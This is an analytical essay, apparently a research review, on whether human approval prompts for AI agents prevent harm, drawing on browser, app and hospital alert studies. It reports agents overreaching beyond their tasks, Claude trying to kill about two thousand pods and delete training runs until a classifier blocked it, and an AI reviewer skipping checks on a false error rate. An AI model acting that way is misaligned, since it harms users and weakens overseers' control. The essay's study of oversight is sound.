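| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
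| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Many people probably welcomed the call to the airport, but Yan counted any action the task didn't require as overreach. Leaving out the call raises the share blocked to 68% for people who approved everything and to about 45% for people with rules, so the gap between the designs remains.

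Some approvals conflicted with what people had said they wanted, though. Before the task, participants judged similar examples. People in the group with rules later got 56 prompts about things they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, since a $12 policy is easier to accept than an unspecified add-on. The study can't separate a change of mind from carelessness, so its catch rates understate how much unwanted action people stop, by an unknown amount.

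### Why fewer prompts did not bring more care

In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 or 11 prompts blocked less overreach than people who saw 18, which is the opposite of what supporters of rationing prompts would have expected.

The simplest explanation is that Yan's session was too short for anyone to tire. Nobody answered more than 18 prompts, whereas the 5% rate in Anthropic's experiment applies to people who had already answered at least 50. If attention holds up for the first few dozen prompts, reducing the number from 18 to 11 would not improve it.

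Routine prompts may also have taken very little attention. The group with model-screened prompts skipped eight routine ones and saved 22 seconds, less than three seconds per prompt. If both groups spent the same time on the ten prompts they shared, the group that had to approve everything handled the routine prompts quickly and still spent an average of 12 seconds on each of the others.

The prompts were also answered by different people. Someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would not see that prompt, so those who did see it were more permissive. This helps explain the 66.8% approval rate among people with rules, but not their overall result. Of all their overreach actions, including those that a "never" rule blocked, 60% still went ahead, compared with 40% for people who approved everything.

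Yan had also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, which could have made the groups less comparable. However, among the 94 participants recruited before then, the gap was larger, at 25 percentage points.

Writing rules may also have made people feel protected. A person who has just told the assistant to ask first may take the prompt as a sign that the system is working and pay less attention to the action it describes. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the least. But Yan didn't collect people's reasons, and the designs differed in too many ways to isolate one cause.

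Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but some practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues watch an agent less closely once they trust it. If a design cuts prompts and also makes the agent feel safer, that added trust could cancel any gain in users' attention.

If the number of prompts does cause the decline in Anthropic's experiment, showing fewer could prevent more harm. As a rough example, suppose that people stop 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. In a session with 200 prompts and the harm spread evenly through the session, they would prevent 8% of the harm. If a designer kept only the 50 riskiest prompts and let every other action run without asking, people would stop 17% of the harmful actions they were asked about. This would prevent more harm overall only if those 50 prompts covered more than 47% of the harm (8 ÷ 17).

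A moderately good ranking should be enough to achieve that. If the 50 prompts covered 90% of the harm, people would prevent about 15% of all harm, nearly twice as much as before. But the other 85% would still get through, so cutting prompts can't make up for a low catch rate by itself. The simulated reviewer in Turan's paper shows a similar benefit from fewer prompts, but the drop in its catch rate as prompts increase is also an assumption.

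### Browser warnings that people heeded

The largest record of how people answer real security warnings is more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt counted 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Each warning filled the page and advised against continuing. These are the shares that people clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
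|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while faulty settings on harmless sites caused many of the certificate warnings. People therefore paid least attention to the warnings that were most often false alarms, as Herley's account predicts. This pattern fits less well with the idea that people click through every warning by reflex.

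The warnings were also rare. Over about five weeks, Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three, and those that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a minute. Heeding a malware warning is also usually easy because the user can often visit another site, whereas refusing an agent's request holds up the user's own work. The browser results are therefore better evidence of what prompts might achieve if agents used them sparingly than of how people treat them now.

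Chrome's certificate warnings offer some evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see more often. Certificates from unrecognised issuers caused 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of these, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18%, and people clicked through 57% of these, half within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but they also suggest that expired certificates may surprise people more because they often appear on sites that used to work.

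Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If a user left one faulty site at the warning and clicked through to another nine times, Firefox would record two warnings and a 50% click-through rate, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a 90% rate. Allow rules distort the approval rate for agent prompts in the same way. They remove prompts that the user would have approved, so the rate can fall without anyone becoming more careful.

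Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. This may mean that technically skilled people, such as developers, are bolder, though the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings. People also dismissed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one. Adding an "Are you sure?" step to an agent's prompt may therefore do little.

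### App permissions and consent dialogs

People pay much less attention when permission requests are routine. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. At the time, Android listed what an app could access just before the user installed it, and about 90% of apps triggered such a warning.

In both the laboratory study and the survey, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the laboratory whose attention the researchers could assess, 10 had never noticed the list of permissions. Another 10 knew about it but didn't look, and three of those volunteered that they used to. In the survey, only 3% correctly answered three questions about what permissions mean.

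In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of the 25 people in the laboratory could give details of doing so. Two of those five understood permissions very poorly, and one of them couldn't explain any permission correctly, so refusing a request doesn't prove that someone recognised a danger. Only two of the 25 had noticed the permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

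Felt and colleagues suggest that an attentive minority of users might be enough to protect everyone else, by warning them in app reviews. Users of agents lack this protection. An app requests the same permissions from all its users, but an agent's request to delete a particular folder usually reaches one person once.

As in the Batman experiment, inattention can carry over from one kind of dialog to another. In Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010), 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced acceptance. People may therefore be inattentive to an agent's first prompt because of habits they learned from other software. The experiment didn't vary the number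 of dialogs, so it offers no direct evidence about the effect of volume.

### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have studied what happens after people ignore warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a risky dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can usually override the alert.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Clinical experts judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, for example because the patient had already tolerated the drug. For drug interaction alerts, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

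A very high override rate can be correct. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), only 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) were both accurate and relevant to the patient, so a doctor could have correctly overridden the other 94%. The alerts also missed many problems. Ward pharmacists made 244 interventions for 150 patients, and 158 of those came from their own review of the patient's medication rather than from an alert. An agent can likewise do harm through actions that never trigger a prompt.

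Removing trivial alerts doesn't guarantee good decisions about the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, one of the studies in the review, covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices that had already filtered out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40%. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 32% of them inappropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure or to heart damage. The study had no comparison group that received unfiltered alerts, so it can't show how much the filtering helped.

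Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. "Potential" events didn't necessarily injure anyone, but the difference suggests that careful review can identify the alerts that matter, which isn't possible from the override rate alone.

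Alerts don't necessarily make patients safer overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 13 randomised trials, and in eight of them alerts improved what doctors prescribed. Ten of the 13 didn't report what happened to patients, and two found that patients did better. In the remaining one, prescribing improved, but the researchers stopped the trial early because of unintended consequences. Of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after a hospital introduced alerts, or followed trends over time, 48 also didn't report patient outcomes.

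### Answering, blocking and preventing harm

*How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (2024) separates measures of process, such as how often doctors respond to alerts or make prescribing errors, from measures of harm, such as injuries, hospital admissions and deaths. Only five studies in the review had harm as their main outcome.

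Studies of agents should likewise distinguish between how people answer prompts, how many dangerous actions they block and how much harm this prevents. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve ten dangerous actions, and the user blocks six. In one of those six cases, the agent gets the same result another way. In three others, the command would have failed anyway or the user could have undone it in seconds. The user blocked 60% of the dangerous actions, but the prompts prevented serious harm in only two cases. If the user also refused a safe security update and an attacker later exploited the flaw it would have fixed, that loss would count against the prompts.

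| Evidence | How people answered | Dangerous actions blocked | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in Claude Code | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's 1,053 testers | Yes, for one staged command each | Yes, staged | No |
| Yan | Yes | Yes, simulated | No |
| Akhawe and Felt | Yes | Visits to malware and phishing sites | No |
| Felt and colleagues | Yes, including whether they looked | Only users' reports of rejected apps | No |
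| Böhme and Köpsell | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital studies | Yes | Prescribing errors | In a few studies |

The closest thing to a measurement of harm from agents is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which can't show how common harm was across all sessions. Single cases can be more convincing, but they can't show how often harm happens either. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier blocked the commands before they ran, which probably prevented a large loss. This is evidence about the classifier, though, and nobody knows whether a person would have approved the same commands if prompted.

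### A trial that would measure harm

A field trial could measure all three outcomes while people work on their own projects. Companies would randomly assign teams rather than individuals to different designs, because colleagues share code and settings and would affect each other's results. Some teams would be asked to approve every command and edit, some would get prompts only for the most dangerous actions, and some would use automated review that refers flagged actions to the user.

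A fourth group could isolate the effect of prompt volume. It would get the same dangerous prompts as the second group, plus a few dozen routine ones a day. If people in the fourth group stopped fewer dangerous actions, the extra prompts would be the likely cause, since nothing else would differ. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's can support that conclusion.

Real dangerous prompts may be too rare to measure how often people catch them, so researchers could add staged ones, as Anthropic did. Participants would agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they would come, and the staged commands would never run. Because the commands would appear to threaten participants' own files, people should behave more as they normally do than they would in a test environment. The tests would have to be rare, or people would start looking out for them.

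Measuring harm takes more work. Reviewers who don't know which design a team used would check every reported incident and a random sample of sessions, as in an audit of the base rate. They would check again some weeks later, because a leaked password may do no damage until someone uses it. They would also count the delays that unnecessary refusals caused.

If one session in 1,000 led to serious harm under one design and one in 2,000 did under another, the trial would need about 47,000 sessions per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need even more because sessions within a team resemble each other. Most university researchers couldn't run a trial that large, but a vendor easily could.

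Hospitals already have a model for introducing such changes. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* sets out a plan to test, in nine Dutch intensive care units, alerts limited to interactions that experts consider clinically relevant. In this stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually gets the new alerts, but at different times, so researchers can compare units that have switched with those still waiting. Even this trial's main outcome is how often risky drug combinations occur, rather than how often patients are injured.

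Software vendors could do the same with little extra delay, since they often release changes in stages. If Anthropic had chosen at random which customers got auto mode as the default first, and counted serious harm in every group, the rollout could have served as the trial.

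## At what risk reading a prompt repays the time

To decide whether to read a prompt, a user only needs to know whether the base rate is above the break-even risk, the point at which reading is worth the time it takes. That point depends on how large the loss could be, how much reading the prompt helps prevent it, and how long reading takes. Most users can roughly estimate all three.

### The break-even formula

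Herley's inequality leaves out one cost of reading, which is that careful readers sometimes refuse safe actions. With that cost included, reading pays when

base rate × gain in catch rate × loss avoided > cost of reading + expected cost of wrongly refusing safe actions

or, in symbols,

b × g × L > t + (1 − b) × w × r

Here b is the base rate, g is the gain in catch rate, L is the loss from a harmful action and t is the cost of reading. Reading also increases by w the share of safe actions the user refuses, and each mistaken refusal costs r. If reading caused no extra mistaken refusals (w = 0), the break-even risk would be t ÷ (g × L).

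Suppose that a developer's time is worth $100 an hour and that reading a prompt takes ten seconds longer than clicking through it. Reading then costs 28 cents. The break-even risk is:

| Loss if the action is harmful | Reading adds 50 points to the catch rate | Reading adds 13.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 11% | 41% |
| $500 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 245 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 24,500 |

At this hourly rate, $5 is three minutes of repair work, $500 is five hours and $50,000 is about three months.

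The 13.6 points come from the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped. This is a low estimate of the gain from reading, because some testers probably didn't read the prompt. As long as reading helps at all, the break-even risk depends far more on how much the action could destroy than on how well the user spots danger. Using 13.6 points instead of 50 raises that risk less than fourfold, while the size of the loss changes it by a factor of 10,000.

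A developer who bears only 5% of a $50,000 loss has $2,500 at stake, which raises their own break-even risk from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 4,500.

Mistaken refusals also raise the break-even risk. If reading leads the user to refuse an extra 3% of safe actions, and each refusal wastes five minutes, the refusals add 25 cents to the cost of each prompt, almost as much as the reading itself. For a $500 loss, the break-even risk rises from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 470.

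Opaque commands take longer to check. If the user has to spend three minutes inspecting the script behind `python3 setup.py`, the check costs $5 of their time instead of 28 cents. If checking raises the chance of catching a harmful command by 50 percentage points, and a harmful command would cause a $500 loss, checking is worthwhile only when at least 1 in 50 such commands is harmful.

According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At 100 prompts a day, spending ten extra seconds on each takes about 17 minutes a day, or 69 hours over 250 working days, which is worth about $6,900. Reading every prompt would be worth that time if it prevented about 14 losses of $500 each year, or one loss of $50,000 about every seven years.

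### How long to check

The formula treats reading as all or nothing, but a user can also glance at a prompt or study it for several minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should spend checking an AI's work.

In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q. The checker takes κ minutes on average to find an error, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error takes R minutes to repair if the checker finds it, and loses the user c minutes later if nobody does.

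The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q ÷ κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if the error rate is above

κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes five minutes, repairing one takes ten, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes, so checking is worth the time only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

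Above the threshold, the checker should continue until the chance that the draft contains an error they have missed has fallen to 0.85%. Every minute of checking reduces that chance by the same proportion, so the best checking time is

κ × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

Each tenfold increase in the error rate therefore adds the same amount of checking, about 11.5 minutes in the example. A more accurate AI at first makes the work faster but not better, because a checker who follows the rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI makes them in 5% or 50%. The finished work improves only once the AI's error rate drops below the threshold.

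A checker who trusts the AI too much breaks this rule while seeming to save time. Suppose the AI makes errors in 20% of drafts, but the checker believes the rate is 2%. The checker spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but lets ten times as many errors through, and after accounting for those errors is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. In this model, a user who is unsure how reliable an agent is loses less by being too suspicious than by being too trusting.

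The same reasoning applies to a permission prompt. Suppose that ten seconds of looking catches half of all harmful actions and that a harmful action costs $500. A very brief look is then worthwhile once the risk of harm exceeds about 1 in 1,250, but a full ten seconds is better than not looking only once the risk exceeds 1 in 900. The best amount of time to spend looking is about five seconds at a risk of 1 in 900 and about 38 seconds at 1 in 90.

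These times are based on the assumption that a user finds as much in the first second of looking as in any later second. That may be true of a short deletion command, but not of a script the user has to open first. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how detection improves with time, the logarithmic rule failed, but over-trust still never produced work that was both faster and better. The model also assumes at most one error per draft and no false alarms.

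### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Each brief had either no error or one wrong figure that Lijo planted. The reviewer could look up the company's accounts one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of lost time and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines used 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

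When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, rather than increasing its effort gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine lines in just over half of reviews, and at 10% or more, it did so in every review.

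Partial checks would have done slightly better near the break-even rate, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. At a 5% error rate, the expected total time lost was roughly 23 minutes with one lookup, 27 with a full check and 30 with none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in theory, where a small change in a worker's or an AI's ability can switch the worker's best choice from checking the AI's work to using it unchecked.

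In the test of over-trust, 30% of briefs contained an error. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let no errors through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. According to the times given in its instructions, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused a loss of 135 minutes later.

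Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing. Errors got through in 17.5% of briefs.

The experiment is not direct evidence about people, because it tested one model as the reviewer, and that model was given its costs in writing and mostly did the arithmetic. It also corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, whereas the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study sometimes produced evidence of a defect and didn't recognise it. Over-trust may therefore lead people to check less and also to notice less when they do check.

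### What a clean record shows

Since trusting an agent too much can do serious harm, users need to know how much trust their own experience justifies. If a fraction p of prompts are harmful, the chance of seeing n harmless prompts in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 ÷ n, so n harmless prompts in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ n on the rate of harmful ones. After 1,000 harmless prompts in a row, a user can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, or 1 in 333.

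Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations could still have a complication rate of 3%.

The table applies the rule to the break-even risks for a 50-point gain:

| Loss | Break-even risk | Clean prompts needed | Time at 100 prompts a day |
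|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 11% | 27 | A few hours |
| $500 | 1 in 900 | 2,700 | 27 working days |
| $50,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 270,000 | Nearly 11 years |

A user can therefore learn from experience to skip prompts about minor mistakes, but not those about disasters. Learning to skip the latter would take 11 years with the same model, and no developer will use one that long. Past prompts also count as evidence of safety only if someone checked what the actions did. A user who clicked through them knows only that nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is weak evidence that no passwords leaked.

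When the stakes are moderate, the rule can justify checking less. The AI that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. If those briefs count as independent, its error rate was probably below 2.1%. A full check was worth the time only at an error rate of 4.5% or more, so the reviewer could have stopped checking.

The expected rate is a better number to put into the break-even formula than the upper bound. It combines the record with what the person had reason to believe beforehand, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that decisions should use it. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who had the first positive result in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% using the expected rate of false positives but only 1.8% using the upper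 bound, so the figure that seems cautious made the danger look smaller.

With prompts, the upper bound instead overstates the risk. After 1,000 clean prompts, a user who started out treating every base rate as equally likely should expect about 1 in 1,000 prompts to be harmful. For a $500 loss, that is just below the break-even risk of 1 in 900, so skipping is slightly better, although reading would seem worthwhile at the upper bound of 1 in 333.

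Treating every rate of harmful prompts as equally likely means starting with a 50% chance that most prompts are harmful, which no user believes. Someone whose earlier information was equivalent to seeing one harmful action in 1,000 prompts would expect a rate of 1 in 2,000 after another 1,000 with none. For a $50,000 loss, whether reading a prompt is worth the time depends almost entirely on the starting belief, because 1,000 prompts are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Users need evidence from many other people's sessions to tell those rates apart.

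### Rare losses and ruin

Users can also misjudge the size of losses when they rely on experience. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful actions cost $20 and the other one costs $50,000. The average loss is about $520, and 96% of it comes from the $50,000 action. A user who has seen 20 harmful actions has an 82% chance of having seen only $20 losses. A user who has seen only those would put the break-even risk at 1 in 36, but it is about 1 in 940.

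The lost television series may have been a disaster of this kind. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the deletion destroyed months of work.

The calculation so far treats one loss of $50,000 as being as bad as 100 losses of $500. That is about right for a large company, but not for a freelancer with $60,000 in savings, who would lose most of it. Economists often model this risk aversion by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth is equally bad. On that assumption, the freelancer should treat the $50,000 loss as if it were about $107,500, while the $500 loss hardly changes. The break-even risk then falls from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 190,000.

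Risk-averse users have reason to prevent ruinous losses, but they can sometimes do so without reading prompts. If a tested backup turns a $50,000 loss into a $500 one, the break-even risk rises from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 900, and most prompts about that data are no longer worth reading. The backup also works when the user reads the prompt and misses the danger. It doesn't help with leaked data or a payment to the wrong person.

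### Interruptions

Reading a prompt takes time and can also make users lose their place in what they were doing. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a sequence of seven steps from memory and interrupted them by having them type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students lost their place in the sequence, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The rate rose only on the first step after each interruption, and other kinds of mistake didn't increase.

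Programmers can take minutes to get back to work after an interruption. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. Only 10% of the sessions with any editing had an edit within the first minute. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after on-screen interruptions to bug fixes, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks.

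These figures probably overstate the time lost by answering a prompt. Parnin and Rugaber counted a new session only after a break of at least 15 minutes, and a developer who is waiting for the agent has no other train of thought to lose. The prompt also interrupts people who approve it without reading it, so only the extra disruption from reading counts against reading it.

If reading prompts instead of clicking through them disrupted work enough to add one ten-minute recovery for every 20 prompts, the average cost of reading would rise from 28 cents to $1.11 per prompt. The break-even risk for a $500 loss would then rise from 1 in 900 to 1 in 225.

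### When other work is waiting

Reading also costs more when it holds up other tasks. If three other agents are waiting for answers and an hour's delay to each costs the user $50, ten seconds of reading costs 69 cents, and the break-even risk for a $500 loss rises to 1 in 360.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out what this means for a team that reviews AI drafts as they arrive. The reviewer sees warning signs, such as missing calculations, and estimates the risk that a draft contains an error. The draft is worth checking if that risk is above

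cost of an hour of review ÷ (rate at which review removes risk × loss from a missed error)

Reviewing a prompt delays everything else in the queue, and that delay counts against reviewing it. As in Lijo's model, review effort above the risk threshold grows with the logarithm of the risk, but here the threshold also depends on the workload.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. Reviewers have more to check and more missed errors to repair, so the queue grows and their time becomes scarcer. The risk of error at which a draft is worth checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers no longer check a draft with a 20% chance of error, as they would have before.

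The reviewers in the model check less because checking one draft delays the others, not because they are tired or complacent, and they do so just when more drafts are dangerous. An observer could easily mistake this for habituation. The numbers come from chosen parameters, not real teams, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

Skipping checks doesn't always shorten the queue, because missed errors come back as repair work. In one example, tasks take an hour of human time by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI. Most of the AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, but a few come back as long repairs that hold up everything behind them. As a result, AI-assisted tasks wait longer in the queue unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand. Clicking through prompts similarly saves a little time often but occasionally leads to a long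 repair, so a busy user who skips a dangerous prompt may end up further behind.

### Reading selectively

Because the break-even risk varies so much with the loss, one rule for all prompts is rarely the best policy. Suppose that a developer's 100 daily prompts fall into three groups. As before, reading costs 28 cents and adds 50 points to the catch rate:

| Kind of action | Prompts a day | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected loss prevented by reading one |
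|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | 80 | 1 in 200 | $5 | 1 cent |
| Hard to classify | 15 | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | 13 cents |
| Impossible to undo | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $2.50 |

Only the last group repays the time. Over 250 working days, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Time reading | Cost of reading | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 69 hours | $6,940 | $3,840 | −$3,100 |
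| Read nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Read what can't be undone | 3.5 hours | $350 | $3,130 | +$2,780 |

In this example, ignoring every prompt is better than reading every prompt, as Herley's argument suggests, but reading one in 20 is much better than either. A designer who rations prompts would divide them similarly.

The user needs to recognise a prompt's group at a glance, though a narrow allow rule can remove many prompts in the first group.

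In the earlier example with 10,000 actions, 1 in 6 of the actions that an automated reviewer blocks is harmful. At that rate, reading a prompt about a blocked action is worth the 28 cents of time it takes if a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $3.30.

The middle group is the hardest to decide because the developer doesn't know whether 1 in 2,000 of those actions is the true rate of harm. If the rate were 1 in 200, reading would prevent $1.25 of expected loss per prompt and would clearly be worth the time. The developer can estimate the rate by checking a few prompts at random. Checking only the suspicious ones wouldn't show how often the normal-looking ones are harmful.

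Three random audits a day would reveal a large change in the rate of harm fairly quickly. If a new model raised the rate to 5%, the developer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case within 20 working days. Showing that the rate is below the break-even risk of 1 in 900 requires 2,700 clean audits, which would take one person more than three years. A team of 20 who pooled their results could do it in nine weeks. If the auditors notice only half of the harmful actions, they need twice as many audits. They can also audit an action after it has run, when it won't interrupt anyone, because audits are meant to measure the risk rather than stop the action.

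Few developers seem to work this way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which fits a selective policy, but only 20% said they log or audit what agents do. A failure in a safety-critical system could cause physical, medical or operational harm, so the 65 respondents who worked on such systems should have a lower break-even risk than other developers. But they reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

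Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

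Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of changes to the code, were less likely to approve four risky types of action: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production settings and running destructive commands. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs made them more careful, since developers who were already careful may both inspect diffs and approve more selectively.
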